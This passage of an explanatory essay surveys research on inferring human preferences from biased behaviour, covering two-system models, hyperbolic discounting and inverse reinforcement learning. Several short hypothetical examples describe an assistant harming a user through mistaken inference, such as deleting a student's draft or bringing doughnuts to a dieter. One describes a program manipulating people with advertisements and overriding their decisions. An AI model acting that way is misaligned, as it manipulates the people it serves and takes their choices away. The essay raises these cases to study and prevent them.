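
The model leaves out Kahneman's other main ideas. Accessibility plays no part, so moving the doughnuts to a back shelf affects neither this dieter nor a hyperbolic discounter. Monitoring is never lax, because System 2 considers every choice, foresees later temptations and lets the dieter give in only when the control cost of resisting exceeds the benefit. Eating the doughnut is then the dieter's best choice once that cost is counted, whereas for Kahneman it may be an oversight that a reminder would have prevented. System 1 is also much more capable than in Kahneman's account because it has an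 optimal plan of its own, so Kahneman might have objected that the model replaces one rational agent with two.

### Choices in sequence

When one choice leads to another, the control cost depends on what System 1 assumes about later choices. Peysakhovich considers a naive System 1, which values each action as if the dieter will follow System 1's favourite plan from the next step on, and a sophisticated System 1, which takes into account what the dieter will actually do.

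For the naive case, let V₁max(s) be the most that System 1 could get from state s, and Q₁max(s, a) the most it could get after action a. The dieter's reward at each step, after control costs, is

r₂(s, a) − ψ(V₁max(s) − Q₁max(s, a)).

The dieter discounts these net rewards by γ₂. The resulting problem is an ordinary Markov decision process, which standard methods solve by first finding System 1's favourite plan and then the dieter's.

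In the sophisticated case, the control cost depends on the whole policy π. The dieter maximises

V₂(s, π) − ψ(V₁max(s) − V₁(s, π)),

where V₁ and V₂ are the two systems' discounted totals under π. Because V₁max(s) is the same whatever the dieter does, this amounts to maximising V₂ + ψV₁, which Peysakhovich calls the compromise objective.

A little algebra shows how closely the two cases are related. Let Δₜ be System 1's loss at step t, V₁max(sₜ) − Q₁max(sₜ, aₜ). Without chance, Q₁max(sₜ, aₜ) equals r₁(sₜ, aₜ) + γ₁V₁max(sₜ₊₁). If we multiply each Δₜ by γ₁ᵗ and add them up, the V₁max terms after the first cancel in pairs, leaving

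Δ₀ + γ₁Δ₁ + γ₁²Δ₂ + … = V₁max(s₀) − V₁(s₀, π).

In the sophisticated case, the control cost is ψ times the right-hand side. In the naive case, the total control cost is ψ(Δ₀ + γ₂Δ₁ + γ₂²Δ₂ + …). Both dieters therefore face the same cost at each step, but the naive dieter discounts future costs at System 2's patient rate, while the sophisticated dieter discounts them at System 1's impatient rate.

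Peysakhovich illustrates the difference with a choice between stopping and continuing. A dieter who continues twice gets a doughnut, and one who stops at either step gets nothing. With ψ = 0.8 and the same discount factors as before, stopping at the first step has a control cost of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 in both cases, because the doughnut is still one step away. Continuing and then stopping at the second step has a control cost of 0.8 × 0.99 = 0.79 in the naive case and 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 in the sophisticated one. A dieter with a naive System 1 therefore stops early, while the temptation is weaker, but one with a sophisticated System 1 can stop at either step for the same control cost.

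### Does the algorithm find the best plan?

For the sophisticated case, Peysakhovich adapts value iteration, a standard method that starts from guessed values and improves them repeatedly. The algorithm keeps an estimate of V₁ and V₂ for every state. On each pass it calculates, for every action leading to a next state s′,

Q₁(s, a) = r₁(s, a) + γ₁V₁(s′)

Q₂(s, a) = r₂(s, a) + γ₂V₂(s′).

The algorithm selects the action with the largest Q₂ + ψQ₁, replaces V₁ and V₂ with that action's Q-values, and repeats until the values stop changing. Peysakhovich states that every pass improves the policy, as measured by the compromise objective, so the algorithm must end with the optimal policy. This would be true if the two discount factors were equal, but it can fail when they differ.

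An example from Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, shows the problem. Every day a person either works or plays. Play brings a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work brings 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Treat play as System 1's reward and work as System 2's, and set ψ to 1. The compromise values of three plans are:

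always play: 0.5/(1 − 0.5) = 1.00

always work: 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3.00

play once, then always work: 0.5 + 0.9 × 3.00 = 3.20

Suppose Peysakhovich's algorithm starts with the values for always working. Working and playing lead to the same state, so the algorithm compares only today's rewards and selects play on every pass. The compromise value rises from 3.00 to 3.20, then falls to 3.18, 3.06, 2.91 and eventually 1.00 as the algorithm converges to permanent procrastination, the worst of the three plans.

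Its answer can also depend on the starting values, which Peysakhovich says are arbitrary. Suppose a doughnut stays on the counter until the dieter eats it, ψ is 0.5, and the discount factors are 0.6 and 0.99. If all values start at zero, refusing is worth 0 and eating is worth −1 + 0.5 = −0.5, so the dieter refuses for ever. If the algorithm instead starts with the values for a dieter who eats the doughnut (V₁ = 1 and V₂ = −1), refusing today is worth 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.99 = −0.69. Eating is still worth −0.5, so the dieter, expecting to give in tomorrow anyway, eats today. The sophisticated version therefore doesn't always give a unique prediction. Fudenberg and Levine had recommended dual-self models partly because they do, whereas models based on hyperbolic discounting often give several.

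The trouble is that the weight on System 1 depends on when the dieter considers a choice. Today, the dieter weights tomorrow's System 1 rewards by ψγ₁ and tomorrow's System 2 rewards by γ₂, so the relative weight on System 1 is ψγ₁/γ₂. When tomorrow comes, the weight is ψ again. Pitis proved that no fixed set of weights can, in general, combine goals with different discount factors without such reversals. His remedy is to carry the shrinking weights forward as the plan unfolds instead of resetting them. For a dieter with ψ = 5, the weight would fall to 3.0 after one step and 1.8 after two. Because 1.8 is below 2, the dieter would refuse the doughnut at that point. This remedy might suit a machine that serves several people, but it describes a dieter poorly, since making a plan two steps earlier does not make the doughnut less tempting.

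When Peysakhovich's algorithm settles, it has found an equilibrium in which the dieter cannot do better at any step by changing only that step's action. *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems* (2021) deliberately looks for equilibria of this kind, because the usual proof that each pass improves the policy does not hold for these problems. An equilibrium is a reasonable prediction for someone who decides afresh at every step, though it isn't the plan that person would most like to follow.

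The difficulty doesn't arise in the naive case, because all its net rewards have the same discount factor. Fudenberg and Levine point out that their 2012 model, which has the same structure, always has an optimal plan that depends only on the current state.

### The walk to the kale

For his experiment, Peysakhovich placed a doughnut and a kale smoothie on a grid. The dieter moves one square at a time in any of four directions, and the walk ends at either snack. He set γ₁ to 0.6, γ₂ to 0.99 and ψ to 5.

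System 1 most prefers to go to the doughnut, and System 2 most prefers to take the shortest path to the kale. When they start from a corner, both kinds of dieter reach the kale by a longer path that keeps away from the doughnut, and the one with a naive System 1 stays much farther from the doughnut. When they start close to the doughnut, both kinds eat it.

The naive and sophisticated dieters make the detour for different reasons. In the naive case, every step that passes up a nearby doughnut has a control cost, and later control costs are barely discounted, so it is worth walking further to avoid them. The sophisticated dieter goes round as a form of commitment, because once near the doughnut they would eat it. Walking straight past the doughnut would bring the same kale sooner, so the detour does not maximise the compromise objective from the corner, which confirms that the algorithm has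 found an equilibrium and not the optimal plan.

A rational agent would never need such a detour, because they would walk past the doughnut without difficulty if they preferred kale and take the doughnut if they preferred that.

### What the observers infer

Peysakhovich then simulated imperfect dieters of both kinds. He sampled 50 trajectories, which could start from any square without a snack. The dieters chose moves by the Boltzmann rule with a rationality parameter of β = 100, so they made few random mistakes. Three observers were given the true discount factors, and each searched for the rewards that made the observed moves most probable. One assumed a rational dieter, one a dieter with a naive System 1, and one a dieter with a sophisticated System 1.

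Each observer needs a Q-value for every move. For the sophisticated case it should be

Q(s, a) = r₂(s, a) + ψr₁(s, a) + γ₂V₂(s′) + ψγ₁V₁(s′).

The formula in the paper omits ψ from both System 1 terms, which is the same as setting it to 1. This is probably a misprint, because with ψ = 1 a doughnut within reach would be worth −1 + 1 = 0, less than the kale, and the dieters would hardly ever have eaten one. The omission would matter little to the observer's estimates, because ψ affects behaviour only through the product ψr₁. If ψ doubles and r₁ halves, every choice stays the same, so the observer cannot tell from the dieter's moves whether the doughnut is very attractive to System 1 or self-control is very difficult.

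Peysakhovich repeated the experiment 16 times and averaged the results:

| Observer's assumption | Dieter with naive System 1 | Dieter with sophisticated System 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | Wrongly infers that the dieter wants doughnuts | Wrongly infers that the dieter wants doughnuts |
| Naive System 1 | Correctly infers that only System 1 wants doughnuts | Wrong |
| Sophisticated System 1 | Gets the order of preferences right | Correctly infers that only System 1 wants doughnuts |

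The first observer goes wrong because of the walks that start near the doughnut. Suppose the dieter is next to it and could get the kale's reward six steps later. Under System 2's true rewards, eating the doughnut is worth −1 and heading for the kale is worth 0.99⁶ = 0.94. At β = 100, a rational dieter would eat the doughnut with a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁴. A single such move practically rules out the true rewards, and this observer can explain it only by making the doughnut's reward positive. A rational dieter who liked both snacks and took whichever was nearer would end most walks in roughly the same place as the observed dieter, but the detours would remain unexplained.

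The results for the mismatched observers suggest that someone unsure which kind of System 1 people have should assume the sophisticated kind, although Peysakhovich thinks the naive kind is more psychologically plausible. He does not explain why one mismatch does less damage than the other, and he tested only one grid with one set of parameters, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

### How a wrong inference leads to harmful help

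Suppose an automated assistant has to decide whether the dieter would prefer a doughnut or nothing. If it uses the first observer's estimates, it brings the doughnut. This harms the dieter, because System 2's reward function, which Peysakhovich treats as the dieter's true utility, assigns −1 to a doughnut and 0 to nothing. The harm is greater if the dieter was on the way to the kale, since they lose that too.

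The assistant would also wrongly see no harm in putting a doughnut within reach, because an extra option can't hurt a rational agent. Once the doughnut is there, choosing nothing instead has a control cost of 5, so this dieter eats it and ends up at −1.

Asking the dieter may not help, because the answer depends on when the assistant asks. For a doughnut that would arrive n periods later, the dieter prefers having nothing if −ψγ₁ⁿ ≥ −γ₂ⁿ, or ψ ≤ (γ₂/γ₁)ⁿ. With ψ = 5, this holds only from four periods ahead, when (γ₂/γ₁)ⁿ is 7.4. If the assistant asked any later, the dieter would say they wanted the doughnut. An assistant with the correct two-system model would instead keep the doughnut out of reach or suggest a route that avoids it.

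### From simulated dieters to people

Peysakhovich's experiment had no human participants. The successful observers assumed the same model that had generated the data, so their success shows only that the method can recover people's wishes if people behave as the model assumes. He also set out to provide a statistical test for two-system behaviour, but the paper reports no results from such a test.

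The observers had unusually informative data as well, because they saw what dieters did when starting right beside the doughnut. A real dieter who keeps away from bakeries gives an observer few such examples, though the detours are a clue. The observers also knew both discount factors, which nobody knows for a real person.

The calculations are slow even on a small grid because the observer must solve the dieter's whole planning problem for each guess about the rewards. Methods that improved a guess step by step got stuck at very poor answers. Peysakhovich therefore used differential evolution, which keeps a population of guesses and combines the better ones. He left faster methods to future work.

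Some of the model's assumptions are also doubtful. It makes the control cost proportional to the temptation, but Fudenberg and Levine cite considerable evidence that resisting twice the temptation is more than twice as hard. If so, someone who would resist two temptations on separate days might give in to one if they came together. Separate temptations don't interact this way in a linear model.

The model's two reward functions are also fixed. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues that people have several layers of preference, from momentary urges to lasting values, and that all of them change with experience, including experience with AI systems. On this view, an assistant that always steered the dieter away from doughnuts might gradually change how much the dieter wanted them, making the assistant's original estimates out of date.

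### Habit and planning as the two systems

Both of Peysakhovich's systems start with an accurate model of the world and plan perfectly. He notes that a growing literature instead distinguishes the two systems by how they learn. A model-free learner remembers how well each action has turned out in each situation and repeats what has worked. A model-based learner plans using its knowledge of what each action leads to. Wouter Kool, Samuel Gershman and Fiery Cushman, whose work Peysakhovich cites, describe System 1 as closer to model-free learning and System 2 as closer to model-based learning.

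Nathaniel Daw and colleagues published a well-known test of this distinction in 2011. Participants chose between two options, each of which usually led to its own second stage but sometimes to the other option's, where they could win a reward. Suppose someone picks the first option, unexpectedly reaches the second option's usual stage, and wins. A model-free learner will repeat the first option because it has just led to a reward, whereas a model-based learner will switch to the second option because it is more likely to lead back to that stage. On average, people's choices mixed the two patterns.

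Peysakhovich suggests that the systems could have different rewards because System 1 is model-free and System 2 is model-based. A model-free System 1 that has tried a few doughnuts learns that they are delicious, but the consequences for the diet come too late for it to connect them with the doughnuts. A model-based System 2 can include those consequences in its plan. This is plausible, but a model-free learner need not be impatient. Given enough experience and a high discount factor, it can learn to avoid actions whose bad consequences come later. The difference between γ₁ and γ₂ therefore needs further explanation.

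The two accounts also involve different kinds of effort. Kool and colleagues study the effort of planning, which people can avoid by relying on habit. In Peysakhovich's model, planning takes no effort and only resisting temptation does. A person might find it easy to refuse a doughnut but hard to work out the best route to the kale, or the reverse.

An observer could distinguish the accounts by moving the doughnut and telling the dieter where it now is. Peysakhovich's System 1 would draw the dieter towards the new square at once. A model-free System 1 would still draw the dieter towards the old square until it had learned from new experience, so the observer would need to know the dieter's history as well as the present layout. If nothing changes, the accounts are harder to tell apart, because with enough practice both kinds of learner can learn the same policy.

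In *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, Ashton and Franklin (2025) apply the comparison to artificial agents. A trained model-free agent looks up the action for its current state, which they liken to thinking fast. But they warn computer scientists that psychologists still dispute whether people have two systems, so giving an algorithm two systems does not make it more scientifically valid.

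## One behaviour, several explanations: what choices alone cannot settle

Peysakhovich explained the dieter's lapses by giving one person two sets of wants. Hyperbolic discounting explains the same lapses with a single set of wants. A hyperbolic discounter multiplies a reward t steps away by

d(t) = 1/(1 + kt),

where a larger k means greater impatience. (The dieter who divided each reward by one plus the delay in days had k = 1.) The weight falls steeply over the first few steps and slowly after that.

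Suppose someone with k = 1 per day can have $100 on one day or $110 on the next:

$100 today: 100. $110 tomorrow: 110/2 = 55.

$100 in 30 days: 100/31 = 3.23. $110 in 31 days: 110/32 = 3.44.

A month ahead, the person plans to wait for the $110. When the $100 is nine days away, the two options are equally attractive (100/10 and 110/11), and after that the person prefers the $100. Any k above 0.1 per day produces this kind of reversal, but exponential discounting never does.

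How hyperbolic discounters act over several steps depends on what they expect of themselves. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising one step later −16, and enjoying the results a step after that 30. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, which is better than the 0 from staying at home. Once the person has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they would rather go home. A naive person buys the membership and never uses it. A sophisticated person foresees this and doesn't buy it. A resolute person sticks to the original plan and exercises. All three want the same things, but an observer who sees only that someone stayed at home might conclude that they don't care about fitness.

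### A walk past the doughnut shop

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman tried to infer preferences, beliefs and biases together. Their simulated town is a grid with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut store. One walker takes the shortest path to the café but stops to eat at a doughnut store on the way. A rational agent who wanted a doughnut would have gone to the other branch, which was nearer to the start, and one who wanted the café would have kept walking.

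A naive hyperbolic discounter might well take this path. Suppose a doughnut is worth D, the café is worth V, and the discount rate k is 1 per step. At the start, the doughnut is seven steps away and the café nine, so the walker heads for the café if V/10 > D/8, or V > 1.25D. Beside the shop, the doughnut is one step away and the café three, so the walker gives in if V/4 < D/2, or V < 2D. The path implies that the walker values the café between 1.25 and 2 times as much as the doughnut.

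A sophisticated hyperbolic discounter with similar wants takes a longer route to the café to avoid the doughnut store, much as Peysakhovich's two-system dieter does. The two theories differ on whether temptation hurts someone who resists it. In the two-system model, resisting takes effort, so removing the doughnut would help even a dieter who always refuses it. Removing it would not help a hyperbolic discounter who walks past it anyway.

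Evans and colleagues' walkers choose by the Boltzmann rule, using hyperbolically discounted values. The observer considers every combination θ of the walker's tastes, beliefs about which shops are open, type (naive, sophisticated or consistent over time), impatience k and rationality parameter β. Bayes' rule then gives

P(θ | moves) ∝ P(moves | θ) P(θ),

where P(θ) treats all values within set limits as equally likely. The calculation usually leaves several explanations standing. For the walker who gives in, either the choices were very noisy or the walker is naive. If the noodle shop is closed, the detour has another possible explanation, which is that the walker wanted noodles, found the shop shut and settled for the café.

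In one example, the walker eats at the doughnut store on two walks out of three. The model still gives a probability of 0.59 that the walker prefers the café, and this probability rises if the observer thinks very noisy choices are less likely. Under a model without time inconsistency, the observer infers a preference for doughnuts and has to treat the café visit as noise.

Evans and colleagues checked whether such inferences were sensible by showing the walks to people. In one experiment, 120 people who knew that the walker usually went to the café rated four explanations of each walk. They gave the highest ratings to the explanations that the walker gave in to temptation or avoided it. In another experiment, 71 people who knew nothing about the walker wrote their own explanations. They cited false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation, and the model also ranked those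 explanations higher.

In the last experiment, 50 people saw the three walks, and 54% of them thought the walker preferred the café. Evans and colleagues present this as agreement with the model's 0.59. They give a margin of 7 percentage points, but the usual 95% margin for 50 people is about 14, so the result is also consistent with a majority for the doughnuts. More importantly, the experiments compare the model with people's guesses about someone else, and because the walker was imaginary, nobody can check those guesses against what the walker wanted.

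Other explanations would need different models. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) describes a theory in which people save attention by planning with a simplified picture of the world. A walker whose picture leaves out the doughnut store would not think of avoiding it, and so could take the same walk as a naive discounter. This theory is close to Kahneman's idea of accessibility.

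### Planners and rewards

Watching a person for longer cannot by itself settle which explanation is right. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function R paired with a planner p. The planner turns any reward function into a policy, and it contains all the person's skill, biases and blind spots. The observer sees only the policy π = p(R). To make the task as easy as possible, they suppose that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

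Their theorem states that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π for every R. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

Some other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are harmless or can be reduced. Doubling every reward does not change which plan is best, and an observer can narrow down a perfectly rational agent's rewards by watching it in many environments. But if the agent's rationality is unknown, new environments may not help, because its planner could do anything there too. An assistant that guesses the rewards wrongly could do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Everitt and colleagues that, for any policy the assistant follows, some reward function makes it fall short of the best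 policy by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

For someone who eats a doughnut at every opportunity, three of the pairs that fit are:

| Planner | Reward for eating | Reward for walking on |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 |
| Always picks the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 |
| Eats the doughnut whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 |

A person who eats doughnuts whenever they are available could be a perfect planner who wants them, a perversely bad planner who doesn't, or an agent with no preferences. All three explanations predict the same behaviour, but an assistant would bring doughnuts to the perfect planner, hide them from the bad planner, and have no reason to do either for the agent with no preferences. The behaviour also fits a dieter who wants to refuse doughnuts but gives in at the counter. The same kind of explanations can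 be constructed for any policy, however complicated, by starting with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does in each situation and 0 for everything else.

### Why simplicity does not pick out the right pair

Scientists face a similar problem when several theories fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They showed that the three strange pairs are always among the simplest that fit.

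Suppose the simplest pair of planner and reward function (p, R) that fits the behaviour has a program of length L. Running p on R gives the policy π, so a program only slightly longer than L can produce π. A few more instructions turn π into any of the strange pairs. For example, "ignore the reward and follow π" gives the agent with no preferences. Each strange pair therefore has a length of at most L + c, where c is the length of the extra instructions.

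A similar argument applies to the pair (p, R) that people would consider reasonable. Let −p be the planner that reverses the sign of every reward and then plans as p would. Given −R, it does what p does when given R. The reasonable account of the dieter therefore has an opposite that makes the same predictions and is almost as simple. In the opposite account, the dieter wants everything that the reasonable account says they want to avoid, but their planning errors lead to the same behaviour.

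One reply is that the constant c depends on the programming language, so someone could design a language in which the reasonable pair has an extremely short name, but they would need to know the reasonable pair already. A better reply is that even a few extra instructions can matter. If each additional bit halves a pair's prior probability, ten bits make it about a thousand times less likely. However, this does little to separate the reasonable account from its opposite, because a program that minimises costs is no longer than one that maximises rewards, and which account needs the extra instructions depends largely on notation.

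The proof shows that the strange pairs are close to the simplest, but not that the reasonable pair is more complicated than they are. If people's behaviour comes from something like goals and an imperfect planner, the reasonable pair could be the simplest. The strange pairs would then be slightly more complicated, since they would have to generate the behaviour first.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the reasonable pair is not close to the simplest, and they give three arguments. First, biases are full of detail, and a reasonable pair has to specify the size of each error. In a study of anchoring, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. They also argue that what people count as an error varies between cultures and individuals, and even changes when someone hears a new argument.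 Finally, philosophers and economists have searched for a simple recipe for a very long time without finding one.

These arguments make it likely that the reasonable pair is long, but a person's complete behaviour is also long, and the conjecture depends on which is longer. The second argument gives the strongest reason to think the pair is longer. If two people can agree on everything the dieter does and still disagree about which purchases were mistakes, then a reasonable pair has to include a judgement about mistakes that the behaviour does not determine. The conjecture is plausible but unproved, and the result about opposite rewards does not depend on it.

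### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

Under the theorem, an observer may still be able to infer what a person wants, but has to add assumptions about the person that observation cannot provide. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. An example would be that people usually choose well when a decision is easy and they have time to think.

Asking people what they want still requires assumptions, because answering is also behaviour. A dieter who says "I want to stop eating doughnuts" could be someone who always says the opposite of what they want. Almost nobody would believe this, since people assume that others usually mean what they say. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their theorem applies to human observers too. People often agree about what others want and where they go wrong, so they must share assumptions they did not learn from behaviour alone. The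 people who judged the walks for Evans and colleagues seem to have relied on such assumptions when they recognised temptation.

Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a strong hand who calls a very confident opponent. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter her opponent by letting him win and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. The same call fits both of these opposite wants. Reading the procedure in her brain might show whether it uses the cards or the opponent's manner, but the reader would first have to know which part of the procedure represents which.

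The choice of pair matters even more when the observer can influence the person. Suppose a program shows people manipulative advertisements and they buy the product. Their purchases fit either a rational planner who now wants the product or a planner whose wants have not changed but whom the advertisements have overridden. If the program assumes people are rational, it will count the manipulation as a success. Even the right pair can have troubling consequences, because a program that maximises an imperfect person's reward can often do better by taking decisions away from them.

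The essay *preferences as an instinctive stance* distinguishes between attributing preferences to people in order to satisfy those preferences and doing so in order to predict what people will do. A set of preferences paired with a way of choosing can predict someone's behaviour perfectly and still be useless to an assistant trying to give that person what they want.

### A known bias and unlimited data

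Skalse and Abate proved that unlimited data may not reveal which plan is best for a hyperbolic discounter, even when the observer knows that the person discounts this way, what the discounting parameters k and β are, and whether the person is naive or sophisticated.

A small example shows how this happens. A person chooses between eating a doughnut now and refusing it for the sake of a health benefit three days later. With k = 1, a reward three days away has a weight of 1/4. Consider two possible sets of rewards:

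| | Doughnut now | Health benefit in three days |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards A | 3 | 8 |
| Rewards B | 1 | 0 |

With rewards A, the person compares 3 with 8/4 = 2. With rewards B, they compare 1 with 0. The doughnut leads by 1 in both cases, so at β = 1 the person eats it 73% of the time, and watching more visits to the bakery cannot show whether their rewards are A or B. But an assistant planning for this person needs to know which rewards they have. If it uses exponential discounting with γ = 0.9 per day, so that its plans stay consistent, refusing is worth 8 × 0.9³ = 5.8 with rewards A. That is more than the doughnut's 3, so the assistant should help the person refuse. With rewards B, refusing is worth 0, and the person should have the doughnut.

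The general method is to add x to the immediate reward and x/d(t) to the reward that comes t steps later. The person discounts the later addition to exactly x, so both options gain equally and behaviour stays the same. An exponential planner discounts it differently. If x is large enough, and has the right sign, the best plan changes. (Rewards B come from rewards A with x = −2.)

In this example, the observer could learn more by asking the person to order a day ahead. With rewards A, the doughnut would then be worth 3/2 = 1.5 and refusing 8/5 = 1.6, so the person would slightly favour refusing, while with rewards B they would still favour the doughnut. But Skalse and Abate showed that such ambiguity exists in almost any environment where choices make a difference, unless the person and the assistant discount the first step equally.

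For instance, suppose the person's first choice is whether to enter the bakery. Add a reward of 10 for entering and a penalty of 20 one step later. With k = 1, these add up to 10 − 20/2 = 0 when the person decides whether to enter, so they do not affect that choice. The penalty does not affect what the person does inside either, because it is the same for every action there. For the assistant with γ = 0.9, the additions are worth 10 − 18 = −8, which may make staying outside the better plan.

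The assistant could avoid the problem by discounting as the person does, because both sets of rewards would then lead to the same choice. But in the doughnut example that choice is to eat, even if the true rewards are A and the person would be better off refusing. A better remedy is to combine outside information about some of the rewards, such as medical evidence about how much the person's health would improve, with an assumption about how much they care about their health.

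Skalse and Abate give purely mathematical results for environments that always end within a fixed number of steps. They need this restriction because hyperbolic weights shrink so slowly that a small reward repeated for ever would have infinite value. They cite behavioural research in support of hyperbolic discounting but leave open which of their models describes people best.

### Learning the bias from data

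An observer who assumes the wrong bias can also misjudge what a person wants. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but an observer who assumes hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing. An assistant with that belief might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

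Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner from data. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. This assumption is not enough by itself, because someone who always maximises a reward behaves exactly like someone who always minimises its opposite. So they added a second assumption, either that the observer knows what the person wanted in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

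Their tasks were random 14-by-14 mazes in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. The planner was a neural network that took a maze and its rewards and produced a policy. In the method with known rewards, the network learned to imitate the person in 7,000 mazes and then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. In the method that assumed near-optimality, the network first learned to imitate a simulated optimal agent. The researchers then adjusted the network and the inferred rewards together to fit the person's behaviour in 8,000 mazes.

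The people were also simulated. One planned optimally, and the others were naive or sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, short-sighted planners who saw only nearby rewards, or people who were overconfident or underconfident that their moves would go as intended. A noisy version of each, which chose by the Boltzmann rule, made twelve kinds in all. To score a method, the researchers planned with the rewards it had inferred and measured how much of the highest possible true reward the plan earned. For comparison, they trained the same network to assume an optimal person or a Boltzmann-rational one, and they also tried an exact planner that assumed near-optimal behaviour. Some of the scores, in per cent, were:

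| Simulated person | Network assumes optimal | Network assumes Boltzmann | Learned, some rewards known | Learned, near-optimal start | Exact planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 98.1 |
| Naive | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 | 96.1 |
| Boltzmann | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 8.7 |
| Naive with noise | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |
| Average of all twelve | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |

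On average, learning the planner did better than assuming one, but the gain was often small. For the naive person without noise, the method with the near-optimal start scored only about one point more than assuming optimality. For the noisy naive person, it scored slightly less than assuming Boltzmann rationality. Knowing some of the rewards helped much more in that case, but an observer of real people rarely has thousands of examples in which the person's wants are known.

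Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefit of learning was much smaller than the loss from using a neural network instead of an exact planner. The results for people without noise support this. The exact planner scored 96.1% for the naive person, better than either learning method, even though it did not account for the bias. But it failed badly for most of the noisy people, so the conclusion does not hold for everyone in the experiment.

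When the researchers trained the network and the rewards together from scratch, without the near-optimal start, the method predicted 72.4% of the optimal agent's moves in mazes with rearranged walls, up from 63.6% with that start. But acting on the rewards inferred from scratch earned only 2.6% of the possible reward. This score was the same for all twelve kinds of person, which suggests that the inferred rewards were unrelated to what any of them wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would lead one to expect this result, in which the version that best predicted behaviour was also the least accurate about preferences.

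Neural networks have improved greatly since 2019, so the loss from approximate planning may now be much smaller. Better networks would not remove the need for the assumptions, which fit the dieter poorly because someone who gives in most evenings is not close to optimal. Shah and colleagues also doubt that people plan in the same way across tasks, since people may have special rules of thumb for each. A bias measured in a game with known prizes might not carry over to choices in a bakery. An assumption can be useful without being exactly right, but researchers need to measure how much worse the results are when it is wrong.

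### People who are still learning what they like

Evans and colleagues' walkers may be wrong about which shops are open, but they know how much they like each kind of food. People often have to learn what they like by trying things. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who watches films of many genres before discovering that they like thrillers best. A recommendation system has data only on the person's choices, and the early ones are a poor guide to their tastes.

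What the system can learn depends on how the viewer learns. The viewer might be a no-regret learner. After T films, their regret is the enjoyment they would have had from always choosing their best genre, minus the enjoyment they have had. A no-regret learner's total regret is at most f(T), where f(T)/T shrinks towards zero, so the average regret per film disappears over time.

For such a viewer, the system can predict that the last genre chosen is the best. If enjoyment ranges from 0 to 1, following these predictions loses at most 1 + f(T) in total. Each prediction repeats the viewer's previous choice, so the total loss is at most the viewer's own plus 1 for the first guess. If f(T) is √T, the loss after 10,000 films is at most 101, or about 0.01 per film. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved a similar guarantee for tasks with many states.

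They also proved that no system can reliably learn how strong a no-regret learner's preferences are. Suppose a viewer watches only thrillers. Their enjoyment might be 1 for thrillers and 0 for comedies, or 0.5 for both. Either way, they have no regret and make the same choices. Any estimate must be wrong by a fixed amount in at least one of these cases, and observing more choices does not reduce the error. This matters if the cinema stops showing thrillers, because the system cannot predict whether the viewer would enjoy a comedy.

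The other possibility is a Boltzmann learner, who chooses by the Boltzmann rule using estimates of their own enjoyment that become accurate over time. This viewer's mistakes are informative because the viewer chooses a slightly worse genre more often than a much worse one. The system can therefore infer how much more the viewer enjoys one genre than another from the share of films watched in each, provided it knows β. If β is 1 and the viewer has watched 60 thrillers, 30 comedies and 10 dramas, the system estimates that thrillers are worth log(60/30) = 0.69 more than comedies, and comedies log(30/10) = 1.10 more than dramas. Early experiments distort the shares, but their effect fades as the viewer watches more. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the average error shrinks towards zero if the viewer learns fast enough and keeps choosing every genre reasonably often.

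For Boltzmann learners, they only conjecture a bound on the gap between the system's predicted choice probabilities and those of a viewer who has finished learning. If the conjecture is true, it also limits the loss from recommending the wrong genre. In the simple case without states, their proved result already limits this loss, which is at most twice the largest error in the estimates. The conjectured bound would be more useful when the viewer rarely chooses some genres, because the proved bound is very weak in that case.

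No-regret learners and Boltzmann learners both eventually overcome their ignorance, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave learners with bounded rationality to future work. A dieter who still eats the doughnut on seven evenings out of ten after years of trying to resist is not a no-regret learner, because the total loss keeps growing in proportion to the number of evenings. Copying this dieter's last choice guarantees very little. The method for Boltzmann learners would do no better, since any observer using the Boltzmann rule would conclude that the dieter prefers the doughnut.

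## A social media user who scrolls for longer than they want

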